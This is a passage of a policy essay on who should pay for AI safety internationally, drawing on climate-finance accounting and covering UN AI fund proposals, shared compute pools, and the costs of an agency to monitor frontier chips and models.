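Oxfam rounds its total to $32.5–44.5 billion. About $35 billion of the difference comes from leaving out private finance and export credits. Most of the rest comes from loans, mainly those from the development banks. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* notes that loans made up 90% of the finance through international bodies, and that only about a quarter of those loans had better terms than the market offers. Oxfam estimates that the World Bank's main lending arm, which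 serves mostly middle-income countries, could expect a small profit on its 2024 climate loans.

Oxfam's choice of discount rates explains little of its low total for 2024. When Oxfam ran the same calculation with the OECD's rates for soft loans, the total rose only to $36.6–49.3 billion. The choice made a difference of about $10 billion for 2023, but rich countries' borrowing costs have since moved closer to the OECD's fixed rates.

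Oxfam's other choices are more debatable. Counting a guarantee as zero is too strict if the government may have to pay out on it, and Oxfam accepts that shares in companies can help to attract other investors. On the other hand, it relies on the development banks' own figures for how much of their lending is for climate. The range is a reasonable estimate of what developed countries gave up, but it shouldn't be read as the amount developing countries had available to spend.

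Kowalzig and colleagues say their results do not mean the official figures are wrong. Developed countries counted the money as they had agreed to.

### The case for counting loans in full

A borrower can spend the whole $100 million on a metro line, for example, and use passengers' fares to help repay the loan. Sugio Toru, Japan's senior climate negotiator, defended his country's lending on these grounds in *Unlike the US, Japan is paying more than its fair share* (Limb, 2022). He said that Japan charged interest of only 0.1% or 0.2%, and that borrowers had 20 to 30 years before repayments began. Japan kept its grants for vulnerable places such as Caribbean islands hit by hurricanes. Japan itself borrowed from the World Bank in 1961 to help build its first bullet train line.

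Lending also lets a government support bigger projects. A government could spend the $22.6 million that the loan in the example costs on a grant instead, but a city that wants a metro would probably prefer the loan.

The wording of the goal also helps the donors, since they promised to mobilise $100 billion, not to give it away. NRDC notes that public money alone exceeded $100 billion in both 2023 and 2024. Its public totals include export credits, but without them the totals were still $104.3 billion in 2023 and $101.6 billion in 2024. If only public money counts, developed countries met the target in 2023, three years late.

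These reasons support reporting loans at face value, but they do little to justify treating face value as a measure of generosity. Since 2018 the OECD has counted aid by grant equivalent. The loan in the example, if made to a lower-middle-income country, would add about $34 million to the lender's aid and $100 million to its climate finance. Counting loans in full also rewards a government for lending where a grant would be better. According to IIED figures cited in *COP29* (Gabbatiss, Deleja-Hotko and colleagues, 2024), the poorest countries and small island states spent twice as much on repaying debts in 2022 as they received in climate finance. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules now allow countries to state the grant equivalent of their loans but don't require it.

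Some governments also count money towards the official total when they commit it, before they pay it out, and grant equivalents don't fix this. Gabbatiss and colleagues describe a study of $616 billion in climate-related aid that donors had committed since 2013. Donors had not yet paid out $228 billion of it, and there was no payment data for another $69 billion. A delay is normal for a dam that takes eight years to build, but governments don't have to correct their reports when a project falls through. Reuters found three cancelled French projects worth half a billion dollars.

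Developed countries met the $100 billion goal late, on terms that they largely set themselves. Romain Weikmans, a climate finance researcher at the Free University of Brussels, thinks that without an agreed definition nobody can say whether they met it. That is too strong, but nobody can say whether they met the goal that developing countries thought they were getting. The two sides were far apart on what to count. In 2015, India's finance ministry counted only money that certain climate funds had actually paid out, and its total was 26 times smaller than the OECD's.

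The case for loans is much weaker for AI safety than for metro lines, which collect fares. A team that tests chatbots in Amharic has no such income, so Ethiopia would have to repay the loan out of taxes. An AI fund could reasonably lend for computing centres that charge their users, but it should pay for testing and incident response with grants. If it does lend, its members should report both the face value and the grant equivalent of the loans, and count only the grant equivalent towards what they owe.

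### A target with no national shares

Developed countries never divided the $100 billion among themselves, so when they fell $16.7 billion short in 2020, every government could say it had done its part. The OECD doesn't publish how much each contributor provided, so outsiders have had to work out who fell short.

ODI, the British think tank, does this every year. In *A fair share of climate finance?* (Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues, 2025), it divides the target among the 23 countries that have a duty to pay under the 1992 convention:

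fair share = $100 billion × (share of income + share of emissions + share of population) ÷ 3

Each share is a country's percentage of the total for the 23 countries. Income is gross national income in 2023, a proxy for ability to pay. Emissions are the carbon dioxide released on a country's territory since 1990, a proxy for responsibility. Population is included so that every resident of a developed country has the same duty. ODI then compares each country's fair share with the public finance it provided, including its part of what development banks and climate funds paid out.

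Fifteen countries provided their fair share in 2023. Norway, France, Sweden and Japan each provided more than twice theirs. The other eight fell short:

| Country | Fair share ($bn) | Provided in 2023 ($bn) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.73 | 18.41 | 41% |
| Italy | 4.66 | 3.40 | 73% |
| Canada | 4.29 | 3.39 | 79% |
| Spain | 3.47 | 1.94 | 56% |
| Australia | 3.01 | 1.69 | 56% |
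| Greece | 0.77 | 0.17 | 22% |
| Portugal | 0.70 | 0.24 | 34% |
| Ireland | 0.55 | 0.44 | 80% |

The United States was more than $26 billion short, about four-fifths of the eight countries' combined shortfall. The gap remained after it had raised its finance by just over $4 billion in a year, the largest increase of any country. Greece's shortfall was larger in percentage terms, but at $600 million it hardly affects the total.

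It's not obvious why the formula should count population as well as capacity and responsibility, the only two factors in the climate index that Baer and colleagues proposed in 2008. Including population raises the bill for the poorer countries on the list, such as Greece and Portugal, which have a larger share of the people than of the income. But the United States would fall short under any plausible weighting. Limb reports that the news site Carbon Brief, using historical emissions alone, calculated the American share for 2020 as $39.9 billion, and that the country provided $7.6 billion. Just over half of the missing $32 billion would have covered that year's entire shortfall from the $100 billion target.

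ODI's ranking also counts loans at face value. Pettinotti and colleagues acknowledge that France and Japan rank so high partly because they lend so much, and can expect to get much of the money back. ODI credits Japan with $22.3 billion in 2023, against a fair share of $10.6 billion. Oxfam estimates the effort behind Japan's direct climate finance that year at only $4.7–5.8 billion, though this excludes Japan's contributions through development banks.

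ODI leaves out mobilised private finance because nobody publishes the data needed to assign it to individual countries. To allow for this omission, ODI also calculates each country's share of a smaller target of $80 billion. Ireland then meets its share and Canada misses by one percentage point, but the United States is still far behind.

In climate finance, other countries could more or less make up for the United States. Japan, France and Germany together provided about $24.5 billion more than their fair shares in 2023, though Japan and France did so mostly through loans. Making up for the United States would be much harder in an AI fund. Under the equal mix of income and computing power in the six-country example, the United States owes about two-thirds of the $3 billion. If it paid nothing, the other five would have to pay three times as much as planned to reach the total. They would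 be more likely to miss the target, and a joint target would let them all blame each other.

National shares would prevent this only if someone also published what each country had paid. If governments refuse fixed shares, they could at least publish an agreed formula so that anyone could compare each country's share under it with what the country paid. ODI already makes this kind of comparison without governments' help.

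### What is a donated computing credit worth?

Much of the help AI companies offer comes as credits for using their models or computers, like those for Britain's planned biosecurity lab. These credits are hard to value for some of the same reasons that loans are.

Suppose a cloud company gives a national testing team in Ghana credits for one million hours of chip time, which expire after a year. The list price is $4 an hour, so the company announces a donation of $4 million. The team is short of staff and uses only 400,000 hours. Each hour costs the company $1.50 in electricity, maintenance and wear, so it spends $600,000. The team could have rented similar chips from another supplier for $2.50 an hour, so the credits save it $1 million. (All these figures are invented.)

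The $4 million is like the face value of a loan, and the $600,000 is like its grant equivalent, because it measures the cost to the giver. The $1 million measures the benefit to the recipient. Similarly, a 2% loan is worth far more to a country that would otherwise borrow at 9% than it costs a lending government that can borrow at 3%.

The company's cost isn't always so low. If its chips were fully booked, it would have to turn away paying customers, and its cost would be the $1 million or so they would have paid. The benefit to the team is uncertain too. If no other supplier would rent it the chips, the credits might be worth more than $1 million, because the team could not otherwise run some of its tests. The credits would be worth nothing if the team had no engineers.

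Cost is the best measure of whether someone has paid their share, but companies keep their costs secret and could easily exaggerate them. A workable substitute is the price similar customers actually pay multiplied by the hours the recipient has used, which gives $1 million in the example. Counting only the hours used would also avoid the climate finance practice of taking credit for money that may never arrive.

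Even this may be too generous if the team can spend the credits only with the company that donated them. Almost a third of Japan's climate loans between 2015 and 2020 required borrowers to spend at least some of the money on Japanese companies, according to Frontline. The OECD has warned that such conditions can raise a recipient's costs by up to 30%. A testing team has an extra reason to want a choice of supplier, because it may have to report faults in the donor's models.

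The valuation would matter most if a host government put a levy on its developers and let them pay in kind. If credits were valued at list price, the company in the example could settle a $4 million levy with credits that cost it $600,000.

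## How have governments proposed to share the costs of AI?

UN officials' proposals to governments rely on voluntary payments, with no compulsory levy on AI developers and no formula for dividing the cost among countries. Most of the money would help poorer countries use AI rather than protect themselves from it. China and the United States, the two main host countries for AI developers, have each made their own offers outside any common fund.

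### The Global Fund on AI

The advisory body on which Wendy Hall sat recommended a global fund in September 2024. Guterres listed it that month as a "Global Fund on AI for the SDGs", according to the United Nations. The SDGs, or Sustainable Development Goals, are UN targets in areas such as poverty, health and schooling, so the fund was proposed as a development project. Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development* reported that the fund would invest in computing power and models, while a separate network would give researchers around the world computing resources and data.

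The body wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that countries in every region could adapt models to local needs and take part in international work on AI. Governments, foundations and companies would contribute money or services for countries with little AI capacity. The body also hoped that countries that worked together would adopt compatible rules, which was the closest the plan came to addressing safety.

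Governments did not create the fund, but in the Global Digital Compact, agreed the same month, they asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity and to take the body's idea into account. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, which contains the request, stresses investment by companies and philanthropy. It calls for him to consult "potential contributors" but does not mention consulting the countries that would receive the money.

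All the later options are voluntary because governments asked only for voluntary ones. In 1992 they accepted a duty to pay for climate action without specifying how much. For AI, they requested ways to raise money before anyone had estimated how much countries needed, and did not include a duty to pay.

### What would count as enough?

Guterres replied in July 2025 with report A/79/966, which groups countries into five tiers of AI capacity. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable power and internet connections, few experts and little usable data. Those in tier 4 build their own large models. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

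The report describes a "minimum irreducible" capacity that would get a tier 0 country started. The country would need some computing power, data, trained people, the ability to reuse existing models, a national strategy and links to international work. It could supplement a small local facility with rented cloud services instead of building a large data centre. The report does not estimate what it would cost to lift every country to a given tier.

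Guterres expects this minimum to be similar in size everywhere, at least at first. That is reasonable for writing a national strategy, which takes about as many officials in Tuvalu as in Ethiopia. It is much less reasonable for language data, because Ethiopia has more than 80 languages.

The proposed fund would start with $1–3 billion and spend two to four years helping a "cohort" of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1. The report doesn't give the number of countries in the cohort or explain how the sum was calculated. The UN classes 92 states as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally over four years, each would get about $8 million a year, less than the United States spends on CAISI, its testing institute. With $1 billion, each would get less than $3 million a year. Each country would have to buy computers, courses and data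 with this money before hiring any testers.

Little of the minimum is about safety. It would teach officials enough to draft sensible laws and give the country the technical basis to experiment with AI safely, but it includes no incident response team and no laboratory for testing imported models. Countries would add legal safeguards for information security only on the way to tier 3, even though a tier 0 country can already be hacked.

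The fund could also close once it had met its goals. This makes sense for a national strategy, which a country can finish, but a safety testing team has to start again when a developer releases a new model.

### The UN's options for raising money

The report offers a wide choice of ways to pay:

| Option | Who would pay | Basis of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to the fund | governments and philanthropies | "capacity to contribute", with no formula |
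| Transaction contribution | large technology platforms | 0.01–0.05% of certain transactions |
| Digital asset contribution | cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services | a small amount per transaction |
| Development bank co-financing | the banks at first, then borrowers | loans |
| AI development bonds | donor governments | pledges spread over many years |
| Debt cancellation | creditor governments | what the debtor invests in AI |
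| Support for local AI companies | donors and private investors | grants that reduce investors' risk |
| Help in kind | companies, universities and governments | offers matched to countries' requests |

Several of these options would do little for the poorest countries. The report says that countries in tiers 0 and 1 find it extremely hard to get private finance, and that support for local companies will probably work only after a country has the minimum capacity. Loans must be repaid, and a testing team has no income. The remaining options for the poorest countries are grants, bonds, debt relief and donated services.

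To raise $3 billion in a year, platforms would have to apply the transaction contribution to $6 trillion of transactions at a rate of 0.05%, or to $30 trillion at 0.01%. The larger figure is about the size of the American economy. The report does not define which transactions are relevant, so nobody can tell whether either figure is realistic.

The bonds would bring in money faster. They are modeled on the finance scheme behind Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi gets the proceeds at once. The donors' payments then go to the bondholders. In its first five years the scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding.

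Donors join this scheme voluntarily but can't withdraw afterwards, which makes it more dependable than most climate finance. It suits AI less well than vaccines, because a specialised chip is out of date within a few years, while a vaccine given to a baby can protect her for life. The UN suggests bonds for data centres in particular, over an even longer period than Gavi's, so donors could still be paying in 2046 for machines that a recipient scrapped in the early 2030s. A shorter bond that paid for training people would be easier to defend.

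The report recommends spending the money as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, releasing money as countries meet agreed targets. An AI fund could pay a country once it had trained a certain number of people. Donors like this approach because they can see results, but a weak ministry that misses its first target may lose the money it needs to meet the second.

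A steering committee would run the AI fund. Its members would be donors, UN bodies and other groups, including representatives of the recipients. The report doesn't say how many seats each would have. Independent experts would judge the technical merits of each project, and the public could see who had contributed.

### The $3 billion target

In New Delhi on 18 February 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of his own range, to build skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He spoke about keeping people safe from AI in a separate part of the speech.

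Guterres also said that $3 billion was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of a company with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon. $3 billion would be 7.5% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The industry could afford the fund, but Guterres did not ask any company or country for a particular amount.

Governments at the summit agreed on a declaration that 92 countries had signed by March 2026, according to the South Centre, a research body set up by developing countries. The declaration supports wider access to AI through voluntary platforms and charters. Some frontier developers also promised to strengthen tests of how their models work in different languages and settings. For a country whose main language AI models handle poorly, that promise could be worth more than a share of the fund, because the developer would do the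 testing at its own expense. But the companies are to report their own progress through a voluntary scheme.

Little had changed by July, when governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. He asked governments to back the fund, without naming a donor, and said he would "shortly submit" his recommendations on it. Later that month he was still promising to present them soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

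In late November, UN News still described the fund as a proposal by Guterres. Governments had asked him for financing options, and he had given them a target, which commits no one to pay. These UN accounts record no payments into the fund. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical for the UN's work on AI. It is also critical for the fund, which will lose its main advocate before it has any money.

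A related plan has made more progress. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-supported network to exchange knowledge and help build AI capacity. Each government can support its own centre without sending money abroad, which is probably why the plan was easier to agree to. Such a network can spread good training materials, but it can't pay a tester's salary in a country without a centre.

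### What Bridgetown asked for

The proposal closest to a plan for sharing safety costs came from the summit that Guterres and Mottley hosted in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and wanted governments to develop it within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*).

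The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also include "support so that every country can put them into practice", as allAfrica reported. Of all the UN's proposals, this support would come closest to paying for safety itself, but it has no price and nobody has said who would provide it.

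Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own "national AI safety infrastructure", according to Global Issues. Without outside money, each country would pay for its own. A rich country that already has a testing institute could adopt common tests at little extra cost, while a country without one would first have to create it.

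In Article 4.3 of the climate convention, rich countries promised to cover the "agreed full costs" of developing countries' reports. Guterres wants countries to be more open about serious AI incidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. Host countries could begin by agreeing to pay for staff to write these incident reports in poorer countries. The bill would be small, and host countries would learn about failures of their own companies' models.

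The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It calls for governments, businesses, lenders and charitable foundations to put more money into helping the Global South develop its AI capacity in general, rather than safety in particular. Xinhua's account includes no sums or shares, which is unsurprising because the organisers had not planned to negotiate an outcome.

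Twelve days earlier, Mottley had complained about climate finance that "pledges are not payments" (Williams, 2026, *Mottley urges action as climate pledges decline*). A call to invest more is weaker than a pledge, because nobody can later show that a particular government failed to meet it.

### Shared pools of processors

Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. A country would book time on the region's chips instead of buying its own.

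The Caribbean shows why this appeals to small states. A task force of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union reported in CTU's *CAITF Final Report* (2026) that Latin America and the Caribbean produce 6.6% of the world's output but attract 1.12% of AI investment. The Caribbean has fewer than ten companies built around AI. An official of CAF, a Latin American development bank, told a conference that the region lacks data centres with the GPUs needed for large-scale AI, according to the University of the West Indies (UWI). The task force had already proposed regional data centres and high-performance computing in CTU's *CCAITF Draft Interim Report* (2025), so the idea did not come from donors.

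Countries that buy computing power together can negotiate better prices. But a speaker quoted in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* said that sharing it across borders has practical limits, because distance slows the response and some countries require certain data to stay at home. These limits matter for a hospital that wants an instant answer about a patient, but much less for a safety team, which can run thousands of test questions overnight and rarely needs private data. A shared pool may therefore work better for safety testing than for public services.

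A shared pool of computing power would support safety testing only if testers could get time on its chips. At a summit discussed by Duke University, speakers warned that without clear rules the largest contributors could dictate who gets computing power. If a developer donated most of the chips, a team looking for faults in that developer's model might have to wait the longest to use them. The pool's members could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of the hours for safety work and letting an independent body allocate them.

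### What China and the United States offer

China prefers to offer help through bodies in which it has a large role. It sponsored a resolution on AI capacity-building that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. A year later its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to share AI technology with developing countries and coordinate rules. The proposal did not set out what each member would pay.

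This fits China's position on climate finance, which is that it will contribute voluntarily but has no obligation to do so. Developing countries would receive training, technology and open models, and China would decide how much to provide each year. Some of that help could be very useful. For example, a ministry may benefit more from an open Chinese model it can run on its own computers than from a small grant. But the offer is mostly access to these resources, and a country that relied on it would have no claim to further help if China lost interest.

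The American government has been more openly hostile to a common scheme. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. It still planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, so it has not withdrawn from the discussions.

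The Trump administration offers exports instead of a fund. Under an executive order of July 2025, American companies can assemble packages of chips, models, applications and security for foreign buyers, and the government can support the sales with loans and guarantees. The buyer pays for the package, but American taxpayers carry some of the risk that it won't. A government could get good technology and some protection, since the packages are supposed to include security measures. But these loans and guarantees are export credits, which Oxfam counts as zero when it estimates donors' effort on climate.

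The United States would owe about two-thirds of the money in the earlier six-country example, so a voluntary fund would depend on a government that has shown little interest in one. China could also decline and point to its own programmes. Germany or Japan might still contribute, but then the countries that build frontier AI would be leaving the cost to countries that mostly buy it.

### Proposals to share the benefits

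Some researchers focus on sharing AI's gains rather than its costs. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues describe three options. Countries can share the resources used to build AI (such as chips and data), access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. The researchers note that some supporters want to reduce poverty, others want poorer countries to control their own technology, and others want partners for their preferred rules on AI.

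Whether a country receives chips, access or money affects safety. A country that receives chips gains the most independence, but it can also train models that nobody else has tested. If it receives access through a developer's servers, the developer can block dangerous requests, but can also cut the country off. Money creates neither problem directly, and a recipient can spend it on an incident response team. Of the UN's options, only cash grants and contributions from companies' transactions provide money without adding to a country's debts. The regional pools would share chips, but they could limit the danger by checking what their users train.

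Sharing the benefits of AI would not by itself determine who pays for safety. A clinic in Ghana may benefit greatly from free access to a medical model but still need someone to check the model's answers in Twi.

### The Cali Fund as a test

Governments have already tried asking companies to share their earnings voluntarily. At a 2024 UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, they agreed on terms for a fund to collect money from companies that profit from genetic data. A drug company can now design a product using a plant's DNA sequence from a public database, without visiting the forest where the plant grows. Under the terms, companies above a certain size in industries that use such data should pay 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue. At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

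The situation with AI is very similar. Companies in a few rich countries earn money from material gathered all over the world, and it is hard to trace what any one country contributed. Charging a percentage of earnings makes that tracing unnecessary.

The fund opened in February 2025 and had collected only token amounts by late that year. The international decision didn't oblige any company to pay, and a company that did would have had higher costs than rivals that didn't. The fund may still succeed, since governments can write the payments into national law, but its poor first year suggests that a clear rate is not enough to get companies to pay.

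Letting companies choose between paying on profit and paying on revenue would create an extra problem for AI. OpenAI has no profit, so it could choose to pay 1% of profit and owe nothing. At 0.1% of revenue, it would owe about $40 million a year on its third-quarter figures. To raise $3 billion over four years at that rate, the paying companies would need combined revenue of $750 billion a year. Developers that sell only AI take in far less than that. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own most of the world's AI computing power, together took in more than $1.5 trillion in 2025. If they paid 0.1% on all of it, they could raise the $3 billion in two years. They would object, with some reason, that much of the revenue comes from groceries and advertising rather than AI.

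In most of the precedents the UN cites, governments chose to join, but payment was then compulsory. France, the largest supporter of the airline ticket charge for Unitaid, required airlines by law to collect it. Gavi's donors signed binding pledges. Telecommunications companies usually pay into national funds for rural phone service because a regulator requires it.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is the main exception. It has disbursed $65 billion even though it depends on pledges that governments can refuse to renew. It began when millions of people were dying of diseases that known drugs could treat, and donors could count the lives saved. AI safety has no such count yet, and in this respect a voluntary AI fund would be more like the Cali Fund, at least until a serious accident changes the politics.

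### Is access money safety money?

The easiest complaint to make about these proposals is that their supporters talk about danger and then ask for computers. The proposals differ a good deal in this respect:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would receive | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | governments, foundations and companies | the least prepared countries | access |
| New Delhi testing promise | frontier developers | people who use AI in other languages | access and some safety |
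| Support under the risk framework | not settled | any country that needs it | safety |
| Regional GPU pools | governments, companies and foundations | countries with few chips | access, perhaps testing |
| China's capacity-building offers | mainly China | developing countries | access |
| American export packages | buyers, with American loans or guarantees | approved foreign buyers | access and some security |

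Only the risk framework is mainly about safety, and it is the one with no payer.

Mottley gave a good reply in Bridgetown, saying that safety and inclusion cannot be separated because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people (谭). Safety testers need the same computers and much of the same training as people who build crop-disease models. If the Global Fund paid for a computer science department in Lusaka, some of its graduates might later work on incident response.

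This is a reason to expect some benefit to safety, but the whole sum shouldn't count as safety spending, because those graduates may just as well work for a bank or move to London. A donor that wants credit for safety should pay for the testing job as well as the degree. The fund could set aside a share of its grants for national testing and response teams. Even a tenth of $3 billion would be $300 million, enough to give each of 50 countries $1.5 million a year for four years.

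### Would a small fund buy consent?

Another worry is that countries hosting frontier developers could offer a training centre and some chip time, then expect the recipients' political support for rules they didn't help write. About $33 million per vulnerable state is a lot for a small ministry but almost nothing for an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars. The recipients might accept the risks of AI for far less than fair compensation.

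The proposed fund's published conditions don't require countries to vote a particular way. A government can accept a grant and still criticise the donor, as governments often do in climate talks. Recipients would also have some say on the steering committee. It would be strange for a government to refuse money for a data centre because someone should have offered more.

The worry is still reasonable, because even without written conditions, a country that expects to apply for a second grant may avoid offending the people who decide. Long grants with fixed criteria would help more than a seat on a committee. The agreement could also state that accepting money does not settle any claim for harm, so a country that took a grant in 2027 could still seek compensation for an accident in 2029.

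### Does the UN need another fund?

The UN already has a pooled fund for the development goals, part of which is for digital projects. UN agencies assess countries' readiness for AI, train officials and help write national strategies. Development banks lend for digital infrastructure, and a summit in 2025 announced a $60 billion AI fund for Africa. A new fund would need its own staff, rules and application forms, and a small ministry might spend more time applying for money than working on AI. The South Centre describes AI governance as already fragmented, with many forums working on the same issues. A/79/966 acknowledges the risk of duplication and cites recent problems caused by having too many separate climate funds.

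The case for a new fund is that existing ones do not do this job well. According to the advisory body, they struggle to raise private money, have little expertise in AI, and don't always pay anyone outside the UN. The report also estimates that even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still be left out.

The critics of a new fund probably have the better argument on access to AI. A government that wants to pay for AI courses or data centres can already do so through a development bank, and adding AI experts to the UN's existing fund would cost less than creating a new one. The coordination platform proposed in A/79/966, where donors would compare plans without pooling their money, would also prevent some of the waste.

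A new fund for safety testing would duplicate much less existing work than one for data centres. A development bank can lend for a data centre, but it is not set up to keep a team of Amharic speakers checking each new model. If governments create only one new fund for AI, it should be for safety testing.

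## Who should pay to monitor frontier chips and models?

A fund for safety testing would help a country check the AI models it imports, but it would not reveal what developers are training next, or where. Tracking that across borders through compute governance would require an international agency to keep a register of large computing centres, inspect them and test the models trained there. Most of its inspectors would work in two countries, although people in every country would benefit from the protection.

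### What a monitoring agency would cost

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists several tools for monitoring chips and models. An international register would record who holds advanced AI chips. Cloud companies and developers would report how much computing power they used to train each model. Monitors could also check what a data centre's chips are doing while keeping the owner's data private. Sastry and colleagues caution that some of these ideas still need basic research, though people are already trying out others.

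The cost of similar work elsewhere gives a rough price. Suppose the agency inspects 300 computing centres twice a year, and each visit takes four people a week. That is 2,400 weeks of work, enough for about 60 inspectors. If each member of staff costs $250,000 a year, the budget might look like this:

| Job | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and computing centres | 40 staff | $10 million |
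| Inspection | 60 inspectors, plus the same again for travel and equipment | $30 million |
| Testing of models | a team the size of a large national institute | $100 million |
| Headquarters, lawyers, translators and computer security | a guess | $40 million |
| Total | | $180 million |

The testing figure has the best support, since it lies between IFP's estimate of what the American testing centre needs ($84 million) and what Britain will probably spend on its institute (about $120 million). The other figures are invented, but the total is not unreasonable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly $200 million a year checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The examples below also use $200 million for the AI agency.

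Testing takes more than half of the money and is the hardest part to limit, because the work grows with every new model. Security could cost more than the figure in the table. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could leak commercial and strategic secrets, and an agency that held copies of frontier models would attract thieves.

The budget leaves out what companies would spend on preparing reports and hosting inspectors, as well as customs work in countries without frontier developers. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so a register would miss many chips unless officials in transit countries recorded what passed through their ports.

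### Who gets the inspectors and who gets the protection

The United States and China have about four-fifths of the AI computing power added since 2022, so inspectors who divided their time in proportion would spend four days out of five there. ("Host" here means a country where the computing centres stand, wherever the companies that use them have their headquarters.)

The benefits would spread much further. The World Internet Conference report argues that one country's rules can do little to restrain AI, but that no country can escape its effects. If an inspector in Texas finds a dangerous training run in time, a bank in Tirana is also safer, and Albania has no practical way to buy that protection itself.

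Computing power is a weak indicator of danger, but it is a much better measure of the work a country creates for inspectors, who have to visit even a computing centre that only forecasts the weather. A charge on computing power can therefore be a fair inspection fee, even for someone who doesn't accept computing power as a measure of blame.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that more than 1,200 people, including some senior executives, had signed by the next day. The number later reached 1,386. The signatories were asking for the world to have the option to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. The world now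 lacks that option because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

The statement specifies no amount or payer. American "support" presumably includes some money, but the signatories did not say whether other governments or their own employers should contribute. Nor did they mention countries without frontier companies, except perhaps as part of "society at large". These omissions are understandable in a three-paragraph text. But one signatory commented that pacing "works only if it is done internationally", which makes it hard to put off for long the question of who should pay.

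Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made more detailed proposals. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

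None of the five is a rule for sharing costs between countries. Since this would be American law, American companies and whichever agency enforced it would be the first to pay. According to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that concerns payment after an accident.

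Some of the outside testing has begun. Anthropic is working with METR, a non-profit evaluator, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four, had warned in September that evaluations inside companies may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources (*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

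Amodei compares these evaluators with the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. The main American supervisor of national banks pays its examiners mostly from fees it charges the banks, and larger banks pay more. The supervisor picks the examiners, so a bank can't choose a more lenient one. An AI agency could charge developers the same way.

None of this amounts to an agreement between governments to pay for monitoring. In September six large American AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), but Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents.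 A hotline costs very little and needs no inspectors, while an agency with inspectors in both countries looks a long way off.

### How long would other countries wait?

Amodei recommends that after training a new frontier model, a company wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The wait does not delay the new model's public release, so a hospital in Ghana could have it on the first day, but the next model would arrive later than it otherwise would.

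How much later the next model would arrive depends on how much AI helps with the research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If the company lost all of that help during a 14-day wait, it would do only about seven days' worth of its usual work, so the next model would be about a week late. A 90-day wait would make it about 45 days late. Both estimates are too pessimistic because the company could still use older models.

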